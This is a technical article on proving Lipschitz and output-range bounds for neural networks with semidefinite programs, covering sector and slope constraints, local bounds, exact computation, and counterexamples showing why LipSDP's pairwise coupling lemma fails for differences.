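A reachability proof, which shows that c·f(x) ≤ d for every x in X, uses the earlier condition M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0. Written out, it asks for weights such that

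p(x) + wᵀΛ(W₁x + b₁ − w) + c·(W₂w + b₂) − d ≤ 0 for all vectors x and w.

Here p(x) is the weighted sum of the input constraints, and the next term is the weighted sum of the sector constraints. The bias b₁ appears in the term wᵀΛb₁, which is linear in w, and b₂ appears in the constant c·b₂. The matrix form of the inequality therefore needs the longer vector (x, w, 1).

A Lipschitz proof starts from the slope restriction and works with differences:

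1. Add the weighted slope constraints, which gives ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.
2. Substitute for Δv. Since (W₁x + b₁) − (W₁x′ + b₁) = W₁Δx, the bias b₁ cancels.
3. Write the output difference as Δf = W₂Δw, where b₂ cancels too.
4. Find weights for which

   ‖W₂Δw‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2ΔwᵀΛ(W₁Δx − Δw) ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δw.

For the differences between any two actual runs, the last term is non-negative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖². Every term is quadratic, so the vector (Δx, Δw) needs no constant entry of 1. The matrix with rows (−L²I, W₁ᵀΛ) and (ΛW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2Λ) must be negative semidefinite. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues use this condition in LipSDP, for slopes in [0, 1] and a diagonal multiplier. Minimising L² over Λ gives the best bound of this form. Replacing the first two terms gives proofs of the other quadratic properties in the table.

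Because the biases cancel, one Lipschitz proof covers every network with the same weights, whatever its biases. A small ReLU network shows the effect:

f(x) = φ(x + b) − φ(−x + b).

With b = 0 this is f(x) = x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. With b = 1 both neurons are active between −1 and 1, where f(x) = 2x, so the constant is 2. Any bound that ignores b must be at least 2. The template attains 2 by giving both neurons weight 2:

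4Δx² − Δf² = (2Δx − Δf)² + 4Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) + 4Δw₂(−Δx − Δw₂) + 2(Δw₁ + Δw₂)².

Here Δw₁ and Δw₂ are the changes in the two neurons' outputs, and Δf = Δw₁ − Δw₂. The slope restriction makes the two middle products non-negative, so |Δf| ≤ 2|Δx|.

The outputs for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 do depend on b, as does the range that the sector constraints allow.

| b | True outputs | Outputs allowed by the sector | True Lipschitz constant | Lipschitz bound from slopes |
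|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] | 2 | 2 |

For b = 3 and x = 1, the neurons' inputs are 4 and 2. The sector allows outputs of 4 and 0, which give f = 4, although the ReLU outputs are 4 and 2.

### Why a sector bound cannot prove a Lipschitz bound

Suppose one tries to prove a Lipschitz bound for a single neuron, f(x) = φ(x), from the sector [0, 1] alone. Make two copies and give both the input 1. The sector constraint allows any output between 0 and 1, so one copy may return 0 and the other 1. The inputs are equal, and a Lipschitz bound would require

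|1 − 0| ≤ L·|1 − 1| = 0,

which is false for every L.

No choice of weights can get around this. With weights λ and λ′ on the constraints of the two copies, the S-procedure needs

L²(v − v′)² − (w − w′)² − λw(v − w) − λ′w′(v′ − w′) ≥ 0

for all values of the four variables. At v = v′ = 1, w = 1 and w′ = 0, the left-hand side is −1, whatever L, λ and λ′ are. The argument works for any sector [a, b] with a < b, since the input 1 then allows both a and b as outputs.

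Both copies use the same function, so equal inputs give equal outputs. The sector constraints don't include this fact, so a proof would have to add it. Adding it still wouldn't give a finite L, because the function v(1 + sin v)/2 is in the sector [0, 1] and has arbitrarily steep slopes.

Constraints on single inputs can prove a Lipschitz bound if they allow exactly one output for each input, as the conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0 do for ReLU. Two copies with equal inputs must then have equal outputs, which rules out the counterexample. Such constraints determine the function completely, so every true statement about it follows from them, including the value of its Lipschitz constant. The sector constraint cannot prove a Lipschitz bound because it is loose, and the same is true of any pointwise description that allows two different outputs at one input, even if the gap between them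 is small.

Global robustness, unlike a Lipschitz bound, tolerates some looseness, since it permits an output change of up to δ even for nearly equal inputs. If a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, that pointwise fact alone proves global robustness with δ = 1. Smaller values of δ are harder to reach this way, as an example from Wang and colleagues illustrates. Their ReLU network computes

h₁ = φ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = φ(−0.5x₁ + x₂), f(x) = φ(h₁ − h₂),

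with both inputs between −1 and 1. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2.

For a faster calculation, they replace each ReLU with linear inequalities. When v lies between −1.5 and 1.5, these are w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w ≤ (v + 1.5)/2. Applied to each copy separately, they allow far too much. At x = (0.6, 0.3) the true output is 0.75, but one copy may return 0 and the other 1.3125:

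| | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True network | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| One copy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Other copy | 1.125 | 0 | 1.3125 |

Reducing the permitted input change from 0.1 to zero would still leave a bound of at least 1.3125. Wang and colleagues report a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for the output difference, which is 10.9 times as wide as the true range. The lower end is looser than necessary, because they also find that each copy's output lies between 0 and 1.44, so the two outputs can differ by at most 1.44.

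Adding variables for the differences Δv and Δw at every hidden neuron, and constraining them directly, tightens the bound on the output change to 0.275, which is 1.38 times the true value. This method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours, while the exact methods tested could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

This method's difference constraints are also linear, and they lose part of the slope restriction. For a ReLU, Δw lies between 0 and Δv, a region made of two triangles that meet at the origin. If Δv ranges from −r to r, the linear constraints allow Δw between (Δv − r)/2 and (Δv + r)/2. At Δv = 0 they allow Δw to be as large as r/2, whereas the quadratic inequality Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 forces Δw to be zero.

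*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the lost precision by treating Δv < 0 and Δv > 0 as separate cases. Each case contains one triangle, which linear inequalities describe exactly. The paper's program solved more of the 817 verification problems than methods that split on the sign of a neuron's input in one copy of the network.

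### From a Lipschitz bound to a reachable set

A Lipschitz bound also limits the outputs themselves, once one output is known. If every x in X satisfies ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ Lε,

so the reachable set lies in a ball of radius Lε around f(x₀). The proof sets x′ = x₀ in the Lipschitz bound. The bias-free template becomes usable for output bounds because f(x₀), computed by running the network, contains the effect of the biases.

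Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues use the ball to certify classifications. Let g be the gap between the highest score at x₀ and the next highest. The decision can change only if the highest score ties with another, and the nearest output vector where that happens is at distance g/√2 from the output at x₀. The class therefore stays the same whenever Lε < g/√2. With a gap of 3 and a Lipschitz bound of 10, no perturbation smaller than about 0.21 can change the class.

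This certificate requires solving one semidefinite program to find L. Certifying each new image then takes only a run of the network and a subtraction, whereas a reachability proof requires solving a new program for each image.

The enclosing ball is often much larger than the reachable set. One reason is that L describes the steepest change between any two inputs covered by the bound, and the network may be much flatter around x₀. The sigmoid has Lipschitz constant ¼, so for inputs between −20 and 20 the ball around f(0) = ½ runs from −4.5 to 5.5, although all outputs lie between 0 and 1.

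A ball also extends equally far in every direction. The linear map f(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) sends the unit disc to a thin ellipse of area π. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the Lipschitz bound gives a disc of radius 10, which has area 100π.

The choice of norm can make a Lipschitz certificate even more conservative. If each of n pixels may change by up to ε, the allowed images form a box, and the smallest Euclidean ball containing that box has radius ε√n. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, the radius is 28ε. A certificate that uses the Euclidean norm has to cover this whole ball, including many images outside the box.

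A Lipschitz ball can be tighter than a reachability bound that uses loose constraints. In the two-neuron network with b = 3, the sector allows outputs from −4 to 4 for x between −1 and 1. The slope restriction gives a Lipschitz constant of 2, and f(0) = 0, so the outputs must lie between −2 and 2, which is the exact range.

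## Constraints that hold only on a limited range of inputs

The sector bounds and slope restrictions above hold for every real input v. A proof about network inputs from a set X can use tighter constraints, because each neuron then receives only some values of v. For example, if v stays between −2 and 2, it never reaches the flat outer parts of tanh, so both the sector and the slope interval are narrower. Finding the range of v involves only one variable network input, even when the proof is about pairs of inputs.

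### The range of each neuron's input

The range of inputs to each neuron in the first hidden layer is easy to bound. If X is a box with centre c and half-width hⱼ in coordinate j, the input of neuron i differs from its value at c by at most Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|hⱼ, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If X is a ball of radius ε centred at c, the largest difference is ε times the Euclidean length of row i of W.

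Exact ranges take more computation to find in deeper layers, so Hashemi and colleagues enclose them in intervals. They bound each neuron's activation above and below by straight lines over the known range of its input. To find an upper limit for the next layer, they use the upper line where a weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The intervals may be wider than the exact ranges, but a constraint that holds on an interval also holds on any part of it.

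The ranges then determine the local constraints:

| Activation | Range of v | Sector | Slope interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, always on | v ≥ 0 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| ReLU, always off | v ≤ 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| ReLU, undecided | both signs | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| tanh | −r ≤ v ≤ r | [tanh(r)/r, 1] | [1 − tanh²(r), 1] |

For tanh, both the ratio tanh(v)/v and the derivative 1 − tanh²(v) fall as v moves away from zero, so each is lowest at the ends of the range.

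On an input range that is not symmetric about zero, tanh has its lowest slope at the end farther from zero. Its highest slope is 1 if the range contains zero, and otherwise the slope at the nearer end. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) prints a formula for the highest slope that uses the nearer end even when the range contains zero. On [−2, 2], the formula gives 0.071, the same as the lowest slope, although the slope at zero is 1. The paper also gives the constant a as the lowest slope of the exponential linear unit on negative ranges, but the slope at a negative input v is aeᵛ, which is less than a.

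When the input range is limited, a Lipschitz bound can also depend on the biases. One example is the earlier ReLU network f(x) = φ(x + b) − φ(−x + b), with x between −1 and 1. For b = 3, both neurons are always on, so f(x) = 2x and the output range is exactly [−2, 2], whereas the global sector allowed [−4, 4]. For b = −3, both are always off, and the Lipschitz bound drops from 2 to 0. For b = 0, each neuron can be on or off depending on x, and the bound stays at 2.

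*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* shows how loose a Lipschitz bound can be when its proof ignores biases. It constructs networks with one hidden layer of d neurons in which changing only the biases raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value proportional to d. The paper also gives an example in which knowing the range of a neuron's input tightens the bound even though x is unrestricted. The network computes y = φ(1000x) and z = φ(−1000y), where φ is the ReLU. Multiplying the slopes gives a Lipschitz bound of one million, but y is never negative, so the second neuron is always off and z is always 0.

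### Both inputs inside the region

A local slope restriction on [l, u] requires the slope inequality only when both v₁ and v₂ lie in [l, u], whereas a local sector constraint involves only one input, which must lie in the range. For example, a ReLU that is active for every input in X has slope 1 there. If v₁ = 1 comes from X but v₂ = −3 does not, then Δw = 1 and Δv = 4, so the slope between the two points is ¼.

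The range must also have no gaps if the slope limits come from the derivative. For example, the function that equals v between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that interval has zero derivative on [−3, −2] and [2, 3], but the chord from −2 to 2 has slope ½.

Gaps matter because many verification programs cut X into pieces. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program splits the input set, or fixes the sign of the input to an undecided ReLU, and then computes new bounds on each piece, where more neurons are decided. An output bound proved on every piece holds on all of X, because each input lies in some piece.

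Two inputs, however, may lie in different pieces of X. If X is convex, a Lipschitz bound L that holds on every piece also holds on X, because the line segment between the two inputs stays in X and the output changes over the pieces it crosses add up to at most L times its length. A function can be invertible on every piece without being invertible on X. For example, |x| satisfies |Δf| = |Δx| on [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], so it is invertible on each interval, but it equals 1 at both −1 and 1.

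### Mistaking a local sector for a local slope interval

The sector and slope interval of tanh coincide on the whole real line, but on [−2, 2] the sector is [0.482, 1] and the slope interval is [0.071, 1].

Consider f(x) = x − tanh x, a tanh neuron whose output is subtracted from its own input. For x between −2 and 2, the sector gives

|f(x)| ≤ (1 − 0.482)|x| = 0.518|x|,

which is correct, with equality at ±2. Because f(0) = 0, this is also a bound on |f(x) − f(0)|, and it is tempting to read 0.518 as a Lipschitz constant. But the second input in that bound is fixed at zero. The inputs 2 and 1.9 refute the Lipschitz reading:

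f(2) − f(1.9) ≈ 1.036 − 0.944 = 0.092.

A constant of 0.518 would allow a change of only 0.052. The derivative of f is tanh²(x), which reaches 0.929 at ±2, so the true Lipschitz constant on [−2, 2] is 0.929. The slope interval gives the same value, 1 − 0.071 = 0.929.

The algebra of the proof does not reveal the mistake. With α as the lower slope limit and L = 1 − α,

L²Δx² − Δf² = (LΔx − Δf)² + 2(Δx − Δw)(Δw − αΔx).

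This identity holds for any α. The last product is non-negative for every pair if α = 0.071, but not if α = 0.482. A solver given α = 0.482 will still return 0.518 without reporting an error.

| Range | Lower end of sector | Lower end of slope interval | Largest \|f(x)\|/\|x\| | Lipschitz constant of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.924 | 0.786 | 0.076 | 0.214 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.238 | 0.580 |
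| [−2, 2] | 0.482 | 0.071 | 0.518 | 0.929 |
| [−5, 5] | 0.200 | 0.0002 | 0.800 | 0.9998 |

Using the sector bound as a Lipschitz constant is no safer on a smaller range of inputs. Near zero, f(x) is about x³/3, so on a short range [−r, r] the sector bound is about r²/3, a third of the true Lipschitz constant r².

The error would go unnoticed in a network of one tanh neuron, because both intervals have an upper limit of 1. The lower limits matter when signals cancel, as they do in f and in any network with weights of both signs.

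### Certificates for a whole network

Hashemi and colleagues combine local slope restrictions into a certificate for all pairs of inputs in X. They first compute a range for every neuron, then take the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that range as αᵢ and βᵢ. The constraint for neuron i, with weight λᵢ ≥ 0, is

λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

These constraints replace the global ones in the earlier Lipschitz template. If the matrix inequality has a solution, the bound holds for any x and x′ in X, because both runs stay within the computed ranges.

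For a ReLU that is always on, the constraint reduces to −λᵢ(Δwᵢ − Δvᵢ)² ≥ 0, and the left-hand side is zero. The weight λᵢ can therefore take any value, even a negative one. Xu and Sivaranjani note that a solver may return an enormous weight for such a neuron and lose numerical accuracy, so they leave these neurons out of the optimisation and assign them moderate weights afterwards. If every neuron in a layer is linear on its range, they merge the layer with the next one.

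Using a local Lipschitz bound to certify a classification involves a circularity. The bound L(ε) must hold on the whole region of radius ε that the certificate covers, but a larger ε generally gives a larger L(ε). Hashemi and colleagues search for the ε at which the two requirements balance. Their example is a ReLU network for MNIST digits with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. At one image, the output can move by 11.14 before the class could change. If each pixel may change by ε, the condition is

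28·L(ε)·ε ≤ 11.14,

where the factor 28 again converts the pixel limit to a Euclidean distance. The local bound is 6.75 and certifies ε = 0.0589. The global bound of 14.38 certifies only 0.0277, less than half as much. The advantage shrinks on large regions: in their tests on random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew.

### Testing whether a bound is exact

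The bound that a solver returns may be far above the true value. Ebihara and colleagues found a way to recognise some cases in which it is exact. Their method applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounds

max ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

They call this maximum a local Lipschitz constant, although it is taken over single inputs instead of pairs, and it is the distance between outputs, not divided by the distance between inputs. They use the pointwise constraints that completely determine the ReLU.

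The test uses the dual of the semidefinite program, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual's variable is a matrix H whose entries represent products of pairs of entries of z = (1, x, w). A real run of the network gives H = zzᵀ, which has rank one. The dual also allows matrices of higher rank, which may not correspond to any run.

If the solver's optimal H has rank one, it factors as zzᵀ, which gives an input x* and activation outputs w*. The constraints ensure that w* is what the ReLUs return at x*, so x* reaches the bound and no smaller bound is valid. If the rank is higher, the test is inconclusive. Ebihara and colleagues note that they could not draw this conclusion from the looser constraints of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas.

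The first example was a random network with three inputs, six ReLUs and three outputs. With ε = 0.1 the bound was 0.1088, and the test proved it exact after about 0.05 seconds of computation. The second was an MNIST classifier with 500 ReLUs, too many for the full program. But with ε = 0.1 around one image, all but 26 of the ReLUs were always on or always off. Removing those that were always off and treating those that were always on as linear gave a smaller network with identical outputs in that region. Its bound was 0.1416, again exact, and took 2,289 seconds to compute. The class could change only if the output moved by at least 0.1485, so no image within distance 0.1 of the original gets a different label.

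Dividing 0.1416 by 0.1 gives 1.416, which is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant on this ball.

A simpler way to check a Lipschitz bound is to compute the size of the network's derivative at some point inside the region. The Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than this size, so a bound close to it is nearly exact. But sampling many derivatives doesn't give an upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled derivatives, as a tight estimate without a formal certificate.

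### Deeper networks and attention layers

Work since 2025 has extended local bounds to much deeper networks. Xu and Sivaranjani process one layer at a time. They use the layers already processed to obtain a Lipschitz bound Lᵢ for the map from the network's input to the input of neuron i. If the network's input is within ε of x₀, the neuron's input is within Lᵢε of its value at x₀. This range for single inputs gives a slope interval for the neuron, and so a tighter constraint on pairs of inputs, which they use to bound the next layer. The amount of computation grows only linearly with depth.

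The experiments covered random networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer, on a ball of radius 1. For a network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version of the new method gave a bound more than a billion times smaller than LipSDP's. The comparison favours the new method, since LipSDP's bound is global and had to be computed by multiplying the results for blocks of ten layers. The networks used exponential linear units, so the bounds are valid only if the software computes the slopes correctly instead of following the printed rule.

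Another test used leaky ReLU, for which the printed slopes are valid. In a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the derivative at the centre of the region had size 0.0015. The local bound fell sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25 and approached the size of the derivative on smaller balls. On a trained MNIST network, local bounds certified radii that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound. The proof that each step has a solution requires that no neuron's slope interval contain both positive and negative slopes. GELU and SiLU violate this condition on input ranges that extend to both sides of their minimum.

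Some methods instead cover a region with many small pieces. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds a network's derivatives over many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, require a restriction on the inputs because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that standard attention therefore has no finite global Lipschitz constant. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that was tighter than the earlier bounds it was compared with on 5,000 images in ViT-L, an image transformer. A derivative bound at one image becomes a Lipschitz certificate only if it holds throughout a region around that image. *BlockCert* (2025) certified local Lipschitz bounds for selected feed-forward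 parts of TinyLlama, a small language model, but had to assume the Lipschitz property for its blocks in general. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older type of image network.

### Exact local constants

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for a wide range of norms, even for two-layer ReLU networks. Jordan and Dimakis's *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

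Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends exact computation to all continuous piecewise-linear networks. The algorithm splits the region until the network is affine on a piece, where the Lipschitz constant is the norm of a matrix. It discards any piece whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere. One test network had 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, with an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs:

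| Each input between | Exact Lipschitz constant | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 and 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| no limit | 4.23 | 377 s |

For a ReLU network of the same size, the global computation had not finished after 12 hours.

Exact values can also show that a bound is invalid. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, Splittgerber computed an exact global Lipschitz constant of 1.74. The version of LipSDP that uses only a slope restriction for each neuron gave a valid upper bound of 1.84. The version that also links pairs of neurons gave 1.30, which is too low to be a valid bound and which Splittgerber marks as implausible. On a larger network, the version that links pairs gave 5,895, although the exact constant was 10,802.

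## Constraints that link different neurons

The version of LipSDP that gave impossible values in Splittgerber's tests uses constraints between pairs of neurons. These constraints require all neurons to have the same activation function, and they hold for the values at a single network input. LipSDP applied them to the differences between two network inputs, where they can fail.

### Two neurons at one input

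A slope restriction holds for any two inputs of φ, and two neurons in the same run of a network supply such a pair. Neuron i evaluates φ at vᵢ and neuron j evaluates it at vⱼ. The points (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) therefore lie on the same graph, and the chord between them has a slope between α and β:

(wᵢ − wⱼ − α(vᵢ − vⱼ))(wᵢ − wⱼ − β(vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≤ 0.

A coupling constraint relates the activation inputs v and outputs w of two neurons. If the activation function's slopes lie in [0, 1], then wᵢ − wⱼ lies between 0 and vᵢ − vⱼ. This constraint is pointwise, even though it contains differences, because it compares two neurons at the same network input x. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use it to bound a network's outputs.

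Sector constraints alone allow two neurons with equal inputs to return different outputs. The coupling constraint rules this out by forcing wᵢ = wⱼ whenever vᵢ = vⱼ.

The coupling constraint requires both neurons to apply the same function. If neuron 1 applies the identity and neuron 2 applies the zero function, both functions have slopes in [0, 1], but at v₁ = v₂ = 1 the outputs are 1 and 0, which violates the constraint. In a network with both ReLU and tanh layers, the constraint can therefore couple ReLUs only with other ReLUs and tanh neurons only with other tanh neurons.

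These constraints can link neurons in different layers. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas couple neurons throughout the network and compare its layers to the time steps of a system that applies the same nonlinearity at every step. They expect the coupling to help most in deep networks.

### One multiplier for all pairs

A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 neurons give 499,500 coupling constraints. A single matrix can hold all their weights. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so that eᵢᵀv = vᵢ and (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀv = vᵢ − vⱼ. The multiplier is

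T = Σ λᵢᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with all λ ≥ 0,

where the first sum runs over the neurons and the second over the pairs i < j. If φ has slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0, then

wᵀT(v − w) = Σ λᵢᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) + Σ λᵢⱼ(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The first sum is the earlier weighted sum of sector constraints from the diagonal multiplier Λ, and the second adds the couplings between neurons. For a general slope interval [α, β], the inequality becomes (w − αv)ᵀT(βv − w) ≥ 0.

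For two neurons, T has the rows (λ₁₁ + λ₁₂, −λ₁₂) and (−λ₁₂, λ₂₂ + λ₁₂). In general, the off-diagonal entries are zero or negative, and row i sums to λᵢᵢ. Conversely, any symmetric matrix with no positive off-diagonal entries and no negative row sums has this form.

Only the first sum requires φ(0) = 0, because the second contains no sector constraints. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas state their lemma for repeated activations using only the pair terms, so it also covers the sigmoid.

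λᵢⱼ may also be negative if ReLUs i and j are both always on or both always off over a limited input range, because their coupling product is then zero.

### From values to differences

The earlier template for Lipschitz proofs used a diagonal multiplier Λ. The LipSDP paper also allowed the full matrix T in its place. Its Lemma 1 asserts, for slopes in [0, 1], that

ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0

for every T of the form above and any two vectors of neuron inputs. The paper offered three versions of the method, with different sets of weights:

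| Version | Multiplier | Number of weights | Valid Lipschitz bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | full T | n(n + 1)/2 | not in general |
| LipSDP-Neuron | diagonal | n | yes |
| LipSDP-Layer | diagonal, with equal entries within a layer | one per layer | yes |

For a single pair of neurons, Lemma 1 implies that Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ. If the inputs of two neurons change by the same amount, their outputs would then have to change by the same amount, which is false for tanh. Adding 0.1 to the input of a tanh neuron raises its output by about 0.1 at v = 0, but by only about 0.001 at v = 3.

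### The step that fails

Lemma 1 was meant to follow from the valid lemma for a single input. Let v and v′ be the vectors of neuron inputs in two runs of the network. The proof has three steps:

1. For each neuron, define the shifted function ψᵢ(δ) = φ(v′ᵢ + δ) − φ(v′ᵢ). At δ = Δvᵢ its value is Δwᵢ.
2. Observe that ψᵢ has the same slope interval as φ and that ψᵢ(0) = 0.
3. Apply the one-input lemma to the vector of shifted functions.

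Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 uses the one-input lemma, which requires every component to apply the same function, but ψᵢ depends on v′ᵢ and so can differ between components. This is hard to see because the proof uses one symbol for all the shifted functions and writes v′ᵢ as an argument.

The changes in two neurons can follow different functions even when both neurons apply the same φ. For example, if two ReLUs have reference inputs v′₁ = 2 and v′₂ = −2, then for δ between −2 and 2 the first stays on and the second stays off, so ψ₁(δ) = δ and ψ₂(δ) = 0. These are the identity and zero functions that violated the coupling constraint above.

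The diagonal terms remain valid because each compares ψᵢ only with the origin, and ψᵢ(0) = 0 whatever φ(0) is. A pair term is also valid when v′ᵢ = v′ⱼ, since the two shifted functions are then identical, and when vᵢ = vⱼ, by exchanging the two runs. But a Lipschitz proof has to cover every pair of network inputs, and for most of them vᵢ ≠ vⱼ and v′ᵢ ≠ v′ⱼ.

Another way to see the error is to count chords. Two neurons in two runs evaluate φ at four points, vᵢ, vⱼ, v′ᵢ and v′ⱼ, which have six chords between them. The slope restriction holds for each chord:

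- Two chords join the same neuron's points in different runs, which gives the usual incremental constraints.
- Two join different neurons in the same run, which gives the one-input couplings.
- Two join different neurons in different runs.

The pair term in Lemma 1 contains (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) − (vⱼ − v′ⱼ), which involves all four points and so does not correspond to any single chord. A proof can use all six chord constraints, but it must then include the values from both runs as well as Δv and Δw. Incremental constraints with off-diagonal weights can be valid, but this construction does not prove that they are.

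### A counterexample with two ReLUs

Pauli and colleagues disproved Lemma 1 with two ReLUs, whose inputs are (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other.

| | Neuron 1 input | Neuron 1 output | Neuron 2 input | Neuron 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second run | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron satisfies its own slope restriction, with 0·(1.5 − 0) = 0 for neuron 1 and 1·(1 − 1) = 0 for neuron 2. Now take T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, which contains only the pair term. The quadratic form in the paper's matrix notation is twice the product above:

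2ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) = 2(0 − 1)((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −3.

If Lemma 1 were true, this number couldn't be negative. Pauli and colleagues print −2 instead of −3, but −2 is the value for the points (0, 1) and (−1, 0), where both inputs change by 1 while the outputs change by 0 and 1. Both values are negative, so either pair of points disproves the lemma.

### A network with a false certificate

A false lemma can still lead to true bounds, so Pauli and colleagues also gave a network for which the resulting Lipschitz bound is wrong. It has one input x, two tanh neurons and one output:

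v₁ = −x − 1 and v₂ = −x + 1

f(x) = w₂ − w₁ − 0.5 = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 this network approximates cos x, with an error of at most 0.0843. Further out it levels off towards −0.5.

Its derivative is tanh²(x − 1) − tanh²(x + 1). The true Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of this derivative, about 0.933, reached near x = ±1.06. Pauli and colleagues estimated the constant as about 1, the steepest slope of the cosine.

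**The invalid proof.** Both neurons have the input weight −1, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ = −Δx for any two network inputs. Choose T = ½(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ. The activation term in the Lipschitz template is then

2ΔwᵀT(Δv − Δw) = (Δw₁ − Δw₂)(0 − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) = −Δf²,

and the condition to check becomes

Δf² − L²Δx² − Δf² = −L²Δx² ≤ 0.

This holds for every L, including L = 0, so the solver would certify that the network is constant, even though f(0) ≈ 1.02 and f(2) ≈ −0.27.

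The biases explain why the coupling gives 0. If the biases −1 and 1 are replaced by −b and b, then at b = 0 the two neurons are identical, f equals −0.5 everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is 0. As b grows, the constant approaches 1. The Lipschitz template contains no biases, so it gives the same bound for all these networks, and that bound must be at least 1 to be valid. With the coupling, the template gives 0, which is the correct value for b = 0.

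**The diagonal proof.** Giving each neuron weight 1 leads to the identity

Δx² − Δf² = (Δx + Δw₁ + Δw₂)² + 2Δw₁(−Δx − Δw₁) + 2Δw₂(−Δx − Δw₂).

The last two terms are non-negative because each neuron satisfies its own slope restriction with Δvᵢ = −Δx. So |Δf| ≤ |Δx|, and L = 1 is a valid bound.

The simplest Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. Both have norm √2 here, so the bound is 2. This is twice the diagonal bound because it uses the worst direction for each layer separately. In the first layer, Δw₁ and Δw₂ always have the same sign, and the vector (Δw₁, Δw₂) is longest when they are equal. The second layer computes w₂ − w₁, so equal changes cancel.

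| Method | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|
| Coupling applied to differences (invalid) | 0 |
| True constant | about 0.933 |
| Diagonal multiplier | 1 |
| Product of weight norms | 2 |

In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same network to show how a diagonal multiplier improves on the product of norms. They compared it with a network of the same shape whose two weight matrices each have norm 1, so the product bound is also 1. With the weights printed in the paper, the second network's output falls only from about 0.76 at x = 0 to 0.41 at x = π/2, while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.

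### The same coupling at one input

For the outputs of this network, the coupling is valid and useful. At any single input x, the neurons' inputs satisfy v₁ − v₂ = −2. Writing y = w₂ − w₁, the coupling constraint becomes

y(2 − y) ≥ 0,

so y lies between 0 and 2, and f(x) = y − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5 for every real x. In the form that the S-procedure uses, the two limits follow from

2 − y = ½(2 − y)² + ½y(2 − y) and y = ½y² + ½y(2 − y).

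The true outputs range from −0.5 to 1.023, approaching the lower limit without reaching it and attaining the upper limit at x = 0. Sector constraints alone give no finite range over all x, since they allow w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −x + 1 for any negative x. Adding the constraint that tanh stays between −1 and 1 gives a range from −2.5 to 1.5, whose lower limit is still far too low.

The bias difference of 2 appears in the one-input proof, which gives the true constraint y(2 − y) ≥ 0. The difference cancels in the two-input proof, leaving −Δy² ≥ 0, which holds only if y is the same at every x.

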